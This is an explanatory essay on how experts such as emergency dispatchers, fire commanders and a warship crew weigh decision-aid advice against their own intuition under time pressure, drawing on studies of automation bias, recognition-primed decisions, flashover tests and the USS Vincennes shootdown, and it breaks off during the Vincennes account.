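# AI advice and expert judgement when there are only seconds to decide

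## The problem and the terms it needs

Emergency dispatchers, fire commanders, pilots and emergency doctors often have only seconds to make a life-or-death decision. They rely on expert intuition, the fast judgement that comes from recognising a familiar kind of situation rather than comparing options. Many also use a decision aid, which is any system that gives information or advice but leaves the decision to the person. It can be a machine-learning model, a cockpit warning or a printed instruction. Well before modern AI, psychologists and engineers began studying what happens when the aid and the expert disagree. Hospitals and ambulance services now face the same problem with AI.

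In an invented case, a man rings the emergency number because his wife has collapsed in the kitchen. The dispatcher asks whether she is breathing, and he says yes. Software that analyses the call then warns of cardiac arrest on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher has perhaps ten seconds to decide whether to act on the warning. If it is right, the husband should already be doing chest compressions, and more questions will reduce his wife's chance of surviving. If it is wrong and the dispatcher follows it, he will be pushing hard on the chest of a woman whose heart is beating, and the dispatcher will stop looking for the real cause of her collapse.

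The screen could have given descriptive or prescriptive advice. Descriptive advice describes the situation ("probable cardiac arrest") and leaves the action to the person, while prescriptive advice names the action ("start compressions"). The dispatcher must also decide when to override a decision aid, that is, to act against its advice after seeing it. Both the choice of wording and the decision to override are complicated by the possibility that someone's understanding of what is happening in the kitchen may be out of date.

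A stale model is a picture of the world that was once right and no longer is. It can be in a person's head, a machine or a rule, and the kitchen call could involve all three. The husband may have last looked at his wife's chest a minute ago, when she was still breathing, so the dispatcher is relying on outdated information. The software may have been trained on recordings of landline calls, while this caller is on a mobile with the speaker on. The dispatcher's written protocol may date from before the service changed its guidance on compressions. Staleness is hard to detect because a warning based on outdated information looks the same as one based on current information.

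### Automation bias and under-reliance

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley set out the basic terms for how people use, misuse, disuse and abuse automation. Misuse means relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make wrong decisions, and disuse means neglecting it or using it too little. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate (how common the event is among all the cases the aid checks). They used the term abuse to place some of the blame on designers and managers who automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people operating the system.

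Automation bias is a narrower idea than misuse. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies that did not involve AI, describes two forms. A person makes a commission error by following a machine's wrong advice, and an omission error by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. One of the studies shows how easily people make both errors. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulator, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

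In a set of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six that needed a response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the correct information was on the same screen. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. An aid can therefore improve overall performance while causing errors that people would rarely make alone, so an average improvement does not show whether the aid is safe in rare cases.

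Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a person ignores a machine's advice when it is right. The dispatcher under-relies if they believe the husband and dismiss a correct warning. Under-reliance attracts less attention than automation bias, perhaps because an accident makes a better story when someone obeyed a faulty machine than when someone ignored a working one.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

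Lee and See (2004) distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust in automation*, a review that drew on research into trust between people and within organisations. They argued that describing these failures as too much or too little trust confuses the two. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Reliance is what the person then does. In their account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the aid, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload or self-confidence can keep trust from leading to reliance. So can time pressure, because an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but not have time to.

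The students in Skitka's simulator underestimated the aid's reliability, but still followed it in most of the cases where it was plainly wrong. Asked afterwards, they put its reliability at about 81 or 82%, when it was really 94%. A questionnaire about trust would have shown that they trusted the aid too little and missed that they followed it when they shouldn't have. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and similarly concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice when they should.

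Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts an aid and how reliable the aid is in the case at hand. Suppose call-analysis software is right on 90% of quiet calls and 50% of noisy ones, and half of all calls are noisy. Its overall reliability is 70%. A dispatcher who trusts it at a steady 70% matches the average but trusts it too little on quiet calls and too much on noisy ones. Lee and See used "calibration" for the general match between trust and capability, and added "specificity" for how closely trust follows a particular function of the system or a particular moment. Low specificity over time makes a stale model dangerous, because people keep trusting it as they did when it worked. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew kept trusting its automated navigation system after it malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for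 at least a day before it ran aground.

### The four outcomes

The aid can be right or wrong and the expert can follow or override, so every conflict between them ends in one of four ways. Suppose there are 100 conflicts, each with two possible answers of which exactly one is correct, and the aid is right in 70. An expert who always follows makes 30 errors. One who always overrides makes 70. A third expert overrides 20 of the 30 wrong recommendations and 10 of the 70 right ones:

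| | Expert follows | Expert overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (70 conflicts) | 60 correct decisions | 10 errors (under-reliance) |
| Aid wrong (30 conflicts) | 10 errors (automation bias) | 20 correct decisions |

That makes 20 errors, fewer than under either fixed policy. Always following the advice gives 30 errors. Each override of wrong advice removes one and each override of right advice adds one, so the total is 30 − 20 + 10. Overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are of wrong advice.

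The third expert overrode 30 times in all. Suppose a fourth also overrides 30 times but has no idea which recommendations are bad, so the overrides are spread evenly. Nine fall on wrong advice and 21 on right advice, for a total of 42 errors, well above the 30 from always following the aid. Both experts follow the aid 70% of the time, and an observer who recorded only that figure could not tell them apart. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows more generally that if an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their accuracy can lie anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. The gain comes from distinguishing right advice from wrong. Telling people to trust the machine more or less changes how often they follow it, but not that ability.

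Real people can be only a little better than the fourth expert at picking which advice to reject. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people without professional training to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they were correct about 64% of the time. They would have been correct 75% of the time if they had always accepted the advice. Some participants saw a richer display, with separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications and an explanation for each. The richer display made people more likely to accept advice but no better at judging it. Compared with people who saw only the verdict, they followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less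 often (35.4% against 43.8%).

Mishra and colleagues did not record what participants thought before they saw the advice, so these trials do not quite match the conflicts in the worked example. Someone who gives the same answer as the machine may have deferred to it or reached that answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) addresses this by recording a first decision. Each of its four categories begins with a disagreement between a person and an AI, the only case in which reliance is visible.

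In the worked example, all errors also count equally, but in emergencies they are seldom equally bad. Suppose that withholding compressions from a woman in cardiac arrest is ten times as bad as giving them to one who does not need them. If the warning has a chance *p* of being right, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × 1 from following it and *p* × 10 from overriding it. The two are equal when *p* is 1/11, or about 9%. So the dispatcher should follow the warning even if it is probably false, and override it only when almost sure it is false. The figure of ten is invented, but any large imbalance has the same effect. An expert who sensibly follows such warnings can therefore look gullible when judged by the number of correct decisions.

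### What time pressure takes away

With five minutes, the dispatcher could check the woman's breathing by asking her husband to watch her chest and say aloud each time it rises. A supervisor could listen in, and the dispatcher could read why the software raised the warning. Ten seconds is too short for most of this. The dispatcher is left with something close to the recognition-primed decision described by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which the expert recognises the situation, thinks of one typical action, checks it mentally if there is time, and acts.

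Time matters both before and after the advice appears. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 American emergency medical clinicians, cites experiments in which people relied on the AI more when they had little time to look at a case before seeing its advice, and others in which enough time afterwards reduced blind acceptance. One mechanism is anchoring, in which people tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it with effort, and under pressure they stop adjusting early. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 316 people solving logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation before answering accepted wrong recommendations more than participants in the other conditions did,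 but only under time pressure.

The evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on external tools is mixed. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring how much programmers depend on AI, cites seven studies for the claim that it does and calls the evidence robust, which is too strong. One of the more recent experiments, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a modest increase in pathology. But Swaroop and colleagues cite work in which time pressure raised or lowered reliance depending on the task and on when the pressure began, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time. These findings need not conflict, because "reliance" includes both rightly accepting good advice and mistakenly accepting bad advice. Someone with time to check good advice may come to accept it, and someone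 without time may accept bad advice because it came first.

Some of the things that time pressure removes are more valuable than others. In the used-car experiment, participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, twice as long as the dispatcher has for the whole decision, and explanations still did not detectably help them catch wrong advice. When Skitka put students in pairs, the pairs missed as many unflagged events and obeyed as many bad instructions as students working alone. A prompt reading "Verify" beside each instruction had no measurable effect. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of bad instructions they obeyed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not change the number of events they missed. The most harmful loss is therefore probably the chance to get fresh evidence about the patient, though the students with accurate gauges in front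 of them show that people can have such evidence and not use it.

### Evidence from systems without AI

Almost all of the experiments above used students or members of the public, which is typical of the field. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. A student in a simulator has no experience of earlier emergencies to help recognise the present one, and loses little by being wrong. Some of the most detailed evidence on experienced people making real decisions comes from accident investigations and public inquiries, many of which concern older automation or standing instructions. Investigators can often reconstruct what the aid indicated, what the people did and what was true, which is enough to classify a decision as one of the four outcomes.

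The line between AI and older systems is also blurry. Hou and colleagues use "AI" for systems that learn patterns from data and "automation" for systems that carry out fixed procedures, but they acknowledge that some of the tools their clinicians described combine the two. Either way, a person with ten seconds to decide has advice that contradicts what they believe and little time to find out why. The difference affects how people can prepare. A fixed rule tends to fail the same way whenever the same conditions recur, so instructors can teach crews when to expect those failures. A learned model can fail on cases that nobody thought to list, and an expert may have far less warning of them.

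## Fire commanders: how experienced responders decide in seconds

The idea of the recognition-primed decision comes from interviews with American fire officers in 1985. The US Army paid for the research because it wanted better decision aids for its own commanders. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, expected officers short of time to narrow the choice to two options and compare them. They thought this a radical idea, since standard decision theory had people scoring a range of options on several criteria. The officers said they hardly compared options at all. Their accounts describe how experts decide without AI or other automated advice.

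### What the officers described

The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who had served for 23 years on average, about 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Each officer told the story from beginning to end. The interviewer then turned it into a timeline and went back over every moment when the officer could have acted differently, asking what the officer had noticed, wanted and considered.

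This produced 156 decision points. By the officers' own estimates, they settled 122 of them (78%) in under a minute, and many of those in under 30 seconds. One table in the study prints 132, but its other totals give 122. The researchers then sorted the decisions by how the officer had reached them, and kept one huge fire at an oil pumping station separate from the rest:

| How the officer decided | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
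|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Deliberately compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |

A particular past event came to mind in only three of the 127. One officer saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another that had fallen from a roof, and ordered the crowd back. More often the officers had fought so many similar fires that their memories had merged into a general sense of how such a fire behaves. Even the deliberate comparisons were brief outside the pumping station fire, and nine of the ten took no more than about two minutes. For instance, an officer deciding how to get a firefighter into an attic compared a ladder with what was left of the burned staircase and chose the ladder because it was safer.

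### The basement fire

One captain described a house fire from ten years earlier, when he led the ground-floor crew but did not command the whole incident. Smoke was coming from the house, but no flames were visible. His crew broke down the front door, went through the living room and found flames shooting up in the room beyond. They sprayed the flames, which kept returning, and the room stayed hot. It was also strangely quiet. The captain habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open, so he could feel the heat and hear how little noise there was. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement, and part of the floor collapsed within about a minute.

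The captain credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the fire did not fit the pattern he knew. In an ordinary house fire, heat and noise go together and water brings the heat down. Here the fire was beneath the crew, so their water missed it and the room could be both hot and quiet. The captain did not need to know where the fire was to recognise that it was not behaving as he expected.

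The captain's judgement of the fire had been excellent, but moments later he nearly died because he was wrong about where one of his men was. On the way out, the crew asked where this man, Jack, had gone. The captain had sent Jack outside for a rest a few minutes before, but in the confusion he believed Jack was missing and stayed behind. He was at a window asking about Jack when the floor of the next room fell in, and he jumped out.

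### The model step by step

The process starts with cues, such as the colour of the smoke, the type of building or the feel of a roof underfoot. The officer reads these together with their likely causes and the current goal, such as rescuing people or stopping the fire spreading. If the combination matches a familiar kind of situation, the officer immediately knows what to expect next and has a typical action to take. The officer may also have other standard actions in mind in case the first is unsuitable.

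The officer acts at once if there is no time to spare. With a little more time, the officer first imagines carrying out the action in this building with this crew and looks for where it would go wrong. The officer then goes ahead, changes the plan, or drops it and considers the next one. An officer working this way always has some action ready, whereas someone comparing options must finish the comparison before acting.

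A rescue from a road bridge illustrates this mental check. A woman had jumped and was hanging face down, barely conscious, from the metal supports of a road sign while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens at the front. He imagined turning her over and realised that this would endanger her and the crew. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. A standard rescue strap had the same problem, and he could think of no other way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder, which buckles easily from behind, and called for one. He had considered four ideas in less than a minute, one at a time, without comparing them with each other.

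The belt was designed to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler. In his mental check, he had found the faults in two standard methods but missed the fault in the one he chose.

Expectations matter because they let an officer discover a mistake. At a plastics factory, a commander aimed the hoses at what he took to be the source of the smoke. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the heart of the fire. It did not, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. He sent firefighters onto the roof to let out the heat and smoke. They reported that part of the roof felt spongy, and he went up to feel it for himself before ordering everyone off. The fire was much larger than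 he had first thought.

In both the factory and the basement, the officer could tell from the mismatch that his picture of the situation was wrong, but not what was happening. The factory commander had time to look for a better explanation, but the captain had very little, so he left.

### How far the evidence goes

The interviews depended on memory, and 13 of the 32 incidents were more than a year old. Someone who compared two options for a second or two might not remember doing so. The interviewers asked first about comparisons and rules, and looked for other explanations only when the officer insisted there had been none. This makes it less likely that they led officers towards the answer they got. But they did not formally check whether different researchers would classify the same decision the same way, and instead relied on colleagues to reread and question each analysis.

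The researchers also partly created the "decision points". Officers rarely felt that they had chosen anything, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an alternative themselves. If a decision requires having at least two options in mind, many of the 156 decision points were not decisions. The finding that officers seldom compare options still holds, but the exact share depends on what counts as a decision.

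The researchers did not score the decisions as right or wrong, though they found errors of judgement in some incidents. The 127 cases of recognition therefore show how experienced officers decide, but not how often they are correct. Klein and colleagues treated the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model.

The pumping station fire shows that experienced commanders can't rely on recognition when a fire is unlike those they usually fight. In midwinter an oil tank ruptured and caught fire, producing a wall of flame over 15 metres high. Crews came from six small towns, and at first nobody was clearly in charge. Despite years of service, none of the local officers had seen anything like it. One said that "our heads were like stone". After two days without progress, they spent a third just planning. The fire took a week to contain, and the officers succeeded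 largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

Later interviews gave much the same result as the 1985 study. In *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment*, Okoli, Watt and colleagues (2016) questioned 16 experienced officers in Britain and Nigeria about 65 decision points. They concluded that officers judge risk largely by recognising patterns, rather than simply by weighing dangers against benefits. Officers need this judgement even when they have written rules. British guidance told firefighters to take "some" risk to save lives that could be saved and "a little" risk to save property, but an officer still had to judge how much risk a particular staircase presented. The interviews used a later version of Klein's method, so they also depend on officers' memories.

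Helmet cameras avoid part of that problem. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, filmed 23 British commanders at 33 real incidents, then showed them the footage within 24 hours and asked what they were thinking at the time. The researchers coded each stretch of activity as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. Official guidance put these steps in that order, but commanders most often went straight from assessment to action. This pattern held across different levels of risk and time pressure. Two coders agreed on more than 95% of the sequence in three randomly chosen excerpts, a better check than the 1985 study had.

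The footage supports the idea that recognition leads directly to action, but it fits less well with the mental check. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues found little evidence that commanders thought ahead to the consequences of their actions. Both the cameras and the interviews afterwards might have missed a quick mental check. Still, commanders may check their first idea less often than the bridge rescue suggests. According to The Hippocratic Post's *gopro cameras improve firefighting decisions*, follow-up work produced a training method called "Decision Controls", which moved officers towards more analytical decisions in simulations and live burns. So training can change the habit, though more analysis is only an improvement when there is time for it.

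Comparing experts with novices helps show what experience adds. In the chess study that inspired much of this research, grandmasters quickly found the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider the best ones. Hou and colleagues reviewed research on paramedics and concluded that novices try to recognise situations as experts do, but have fewer patterns to match and lose track of what is happening more easily when a scene becomes demanding. In the British footage, how commanders moved between assessing, planning and acting also varied with their experience.

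### When intuition deserves trust

Klein admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its failures. They worked together for several years expecting to disagree, but they mostly agreed. They begin their argument in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with a definition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who held that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, which supplies the answer.

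If that is right, skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues. A burning building usually shows some sign before it collapses, and a newborn with a serious infection usually shows some sign before becoming obviously ill. A share price that is about to rise probably shows no comparable public sign, because traders would already have acted on it. Experts can use cues without being able to name them. Nurses in one neonatal unit could spot infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers took them through specific cases and found cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults.

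The person must also have had the chance to learn the cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Even plentiful feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so his hunches came true because he was giving them the disease.

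When either condition is missing, an answer still comes to mind, and it feels just like a skilled one. People's confidence often reflects how well their information fits together, even when the information is poor. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and was sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he remained just as certain about each new candidate. Since a person's confidence tells us little about whether an intuition is sound, we can judge it better by asking whether the environment has reliable cues and how the person learned them.

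Kahneman and Klein distinguish between noticing that a situation is abnormal, which they regard as a mark of real expertise, and knowing whether one's own judgement is sound, which they think people are generally poor at. The captain in the basement had only a strong feeling to go on, but he was noticing that something was abnormal. House fires have fairly reliable cues, and he had enough experience of them to notice when heat, sound and water no longer went together. The officers at the pumping station lacked experience of the kind of fire they faced, though its cues may have been reliable to someone who had seen one before.

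The same reasoning helps show where a machine might do better than the expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in eight. They tend to do better where cues are weak, because a formula applies weak cues more consistently than a person does, and where cues are so reliable that people err mainly through lapses of attention. But Kahneman and Klein add that an algorithm is suitable only if conditions are unlikely to change enough to make it obsolete. Stable conditions are just as important for human judgement.

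### Old experience and new furniture

The contents of homes have changed enough to make some fire experience a stale model. Stephen Kerber, an engineer at the safety-testing company UL, built three pairs of living rooms and set fire to each sofa with a candle. One room in each pair had modern, mostly synthetic furnishings, such as sofas filled with polyurethane foam. The other had some or all of the kinds of furnishings common in the mid-twentieth century, such as cotton-padded sofas. He then timed how long each took to reach flashover, the point at which fire rapidly takes over the whole room. Kerber reported the results in *Analysis of Changing Residential Fire Dynamics and Its Implications on Firefighter Operational Timeframes* (2012):

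| Test | Modern furnishings | Older furnishings |
|---|---|---|
| Small room | 3 min 40 s | 29 min 30 s |
| Small room, differing only in sofa and chair | 4 min 45 s | 34 min 15 s |
| Larger room | 3 min 20 s | No flashover in 30 min |

The middle pair is the most informative because both rooms had the same synthetic carpet, curtains, television and toys. Changing one sofa and one chair made a difference of nearly half an hour. The room with the older seating contained more combustible material by weight, so the difference came from the type of material rather than the amount. Kerber burned only one room of each kind, and each had a wide opening at the front that supplied plenty of air. The times would differ in a closed house, but the gap is far too large to be a quirk of one test.

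Researchers from UL and from NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, described the same trend towards faster flashover at a U.S. Fire Administration workshop on firefighting tactics. Faster flashover also gives a crew less time to recover from a mistake. Opening up a building can let heat and smoke escape, but it also feeds air to the fire. In experiments by UL FSRI, UL's fire research institute, a crew that opened up at the wrong moment had about eight minutes to recover before flashover in the older type of fire, but only about two in the modern type.

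The officers whom Klein's team interviewed had joined the fire service, on average, in about 1962. One who learned the job in homes full of cotton and solid wood might later arrive at a house where one end of a foam sofa is burning, and expect to have time to walk round the building first. The cues would still be reliable, because the physics of fire has not changed, but the officer would have learned the wrong timing for them and would feel just as confident as before. Officers may even have learned poorly from slow fires, since a crew with eight minutes to spare could open a window too early for years and never find out that it was a mistake.

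Kerber tested rooms, not commanders, so his results do not show how many officers misjudge modern fires. An officer who attended enough of them would presumably learn the new timing, but serious fires have become less common. *Changing Severity of House Fires Related to Building Configuration and Flammability Issues* (Claims Journal, 2013) lists both less time to assess a fire and less experience of fighting fires among the problems. New hazards such as lithium-ion batteries widen the gap between officers' experience and the fires they face, and building materials can do the same, as at Grenfell Tower in London. Long service is therefore good evidence of skill only if the officer has fought enough fires of the kind that occur now.

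### AI at the fire and in the ambulance

AI has so far affected the work around fires more than the decisions made during them. In FireRescue1's *When the machine thinks for us*, Brian Schaeffer, the fire chief of Columbia, Missouri, writes that many departments now routinely use software to predict calls, write reports and decide where to place crews. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers at the scene still make little use of digital decision support, though it relies on studies from 2018 and 2020 and may understate recent use. Its explanation, which fits the 1985 findings, is that many of these systems supply large amounts of information and are designed for commanders who analyse it in orderly steps.

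Schaeffer worries that officers who let software do the reasoning will lose the judgement they need when it fails. His evidence comes from office-type tasks and school students, so it does not show that this is happening to fire officers. His invented example, in which software plans the cover for a city event from five years of data, is more useful. A veteran officer knows about a new construction site and a closed lane that the data do not include, so the software's model is out of date and the officer should override it. With the foam sofa, the officer's model could easily be the one that is out of date.

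An obvious use for AI during a fire is to estimate how soon a room will flash over, using readings such as the temperature at different heights. An accurate estimate would most help an officer who still expects a slow fire. But a model trained on the slower fires in rooms like Kerber's older ones could be wrong by 25 minutes in a modern living room. The model would also need good readings. Kerber had sensors every 30 centimetres from floor to ceiling, recording once a second, and an ordinary home has nothing similar.

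Ambulance crews have similar doubts about AI in the field. When Hou and colleagues interviewed their 25 clinicians in the summer of 2025, most had used AI for learning, but only six had used it for work tasks such as reports. They therefore mostly had to imagine the tools they were asked about for emergencies. Nineteen worried about inaccurate or invented answers, 15 about extra mental load and disruption during a call, and 11 about losing control over their own decisions. One paramedic feared that crews would become "bodies that move other bodies around". Nine said clinicians, especially inexperienced ones, might rely on AI too much and lose their skills.

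They were also used to receiving bad information. Nineteen described reports getting distorted between the caller and the crew. One city's dispatch system could report both a hurt toe and an amputation as a major injury, and one clinician had responded to several calls for abdominal pain and found a patient in cardiac arrest. AI that relied on the dispatch notes would start with the same mistake, but the crew can at least look at the patient.

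When the researchers asked them to imagine AI that was always accurate, the clinicians suggested it could help them interpret heart traces, calculate doses, check a drug before giving it and remember the steps of a rarely used protocol. Nearly all of their suggestions were for assessing and treating the patient or for the drive to hospital. For the moment of arrival at the scene, they wanted only transcription and a record of events, which suggests that they preferred to form the first impression themselves. Their wish for protocol reminders shows that they did want prescriptive advice where the correct steps were already settled and the danger was forgetting one.

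Hou and colleagues argue that ambulance crews decide in the same way as Klein's fire commanders, but their evidence for this is weak. They quote a clinician who warned that instinct leads to mistakes and said that crews "just go off of protocol". That sounds more like following a rule than recognising a situation, and Klein's team classified none of its 156 decisions as following a rule. The difference may come from experience, as newcomers may need the protocol for cases that veterans would recognise. Twelve of the 25 clinicians were basic-level emergency medical technicians, with an average of about two and a half years in the job.

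### Advice that fits recognition

Klein and colleagues predicted from the 1985 interviews that people under time pressure would either ignore decision aids that listed options or perform worse with them. They expected aids that helped people understand the situation to improve performance. They did not test these predictions, although the US Navy later built a display based on this line of research.

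The basement fire shows why the prediction is plausible. Suppose the captain had been wearing a screen that offered him three choices: keep spraying, open a window or withdraw. He could not have ranked them sensibly, because he did not know where the fire was. If the screen had instead shown "strong heat below the floor", he would have understood why the water was not working, and he already knew what to do about a fire under his feet. The message would also have reached him while he was still working out what was happening. A list of options is meant for someone who has already done that and wants to compare them, and these officers rarely compared options.

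The case against a single instruction is weaker. "Get out now" requires no comparison, and someone can obey it faster than they can interpret a description. But it doesn't help an officer who has already read the situation differently to work out who is right. The captain's crew could follow his order without an explanation because they knew him, whereas an officer who receives the same order from a machine has to judge how reliable it is during the fire.

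An officer whose experience is out of date needs more than a description of the situation. "Sofa on fire in the living room" is accurate, but someone who learned on cotton furniture would expect a slow fire and time for a leisurely inspection. "Flashover likely within two minutes" corrects that expectation. An aid can also tell an officer what to watch for, such as smoke that should whiten within a minute if the water is reaching the fire, so that the officer can spot a mistake early. Even a perfect description may leave officers stuck if they have no familiar action to fall back on, as at the pumping station. Those officers needed someone who had fought such a fire before and could tell them what to do.

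## Two mistaken shootdowns: the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Unlike a fire commander, who can usually look at the building, a naval crew or missile battery often has to judge an approaching aircraft from a symbol and a few numbers on a screen. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data about an airliner and shot it down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft after their equipment reported enemy missiles that did not exist. Neither case involved AI in the modern sense. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft and displayed data about them, but people had to identify them. Patriot classified targets by fixed rules and could fire on them automatically.

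### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, on a course towards the ship. The ship's radar detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

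The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor. Its transponder, which answers radio queries with an identifying code, sent only a civilian code.

About three minutes after take-off, the crewman in charge of identifying aircraft announced a possible F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. He had seen a military code on a separate transponder readout. The readout covered one chosen area, which the operator had to move by hand to follow an aircraft, and he had left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day carried radio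 signals unusually far. The code appeared briefly and never came back, but by then another crewman had labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain.

Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He first planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. One officer noticed the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. When the aircraft was within 15 nautical miles, a crewman began reporting over the internal circuit that it was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire.

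The tapes contradict what several of the crew later remembered:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitudes that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft; 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles (first missile launched) | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft; 7,800 ft |

Some of these memories probably formed after the shot. The inquiry traced one supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet to a reading from 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea. But the reports of a descent reached the captain before the launch.

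The investigators never established why the crewman made those reports. He may have confused the altitude with the distance, which was shrinking, or he may have read out the distance and others took it for the altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment," meaning that he was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously made the data fit. Three others supported his report, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently.

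The altitude was on the console directly in front of Captain Rogers's chief air-defence adviser, who could have checked it at a glance but passed on the report of a descent without looking. Rogers relied on him and kept his own display on the gunboats, and the large screens could not show live altitude. Rogers never saw the reading that contradicted the report, so he did not override Aegis.

### Why an attack seemed likely

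Rogers's decision resembles the fire commanders' recognition-primed decisions, because the cues matched a pattern he had reason to fear. Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with American ships that April. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the American frigate Stark, and Washington had since told its commanders they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

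Several of the cues were weaker than they seemed. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings, but its pilots were probably busy talking to air traffic control and not listening to the distress frequency. Some warnings were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would have had little reason to answer them. Rogers also thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, because the airliners he had seen kept to the middle. The corridor was 20 miles wide, but the large screen showed it as a single line.

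The crew also had an airline timetable, and the man who announced the F-14 had checked it when the aircraft first appeared. It listed Flight 655, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. Because the timetable didn't reflect the delay, a check that should have pointed to an airliner made the aircraft look more suspicious.

The crews' experience was misleading in another way. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, although more than 1,700 commercial flights could cross the region in a week. Crews had little reason to challenge an ordinary airliner, so the aircraft they challenged were very unrepresentative of air traffic there. An officer who learned from those encounters would expect the next silent aircraft to be military.

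The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He noted its altitude of about 11,000 feet, the absence of fighter radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular pilgrim flight. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship, but his judgement shows that an officer could reach the right answer from the available data.

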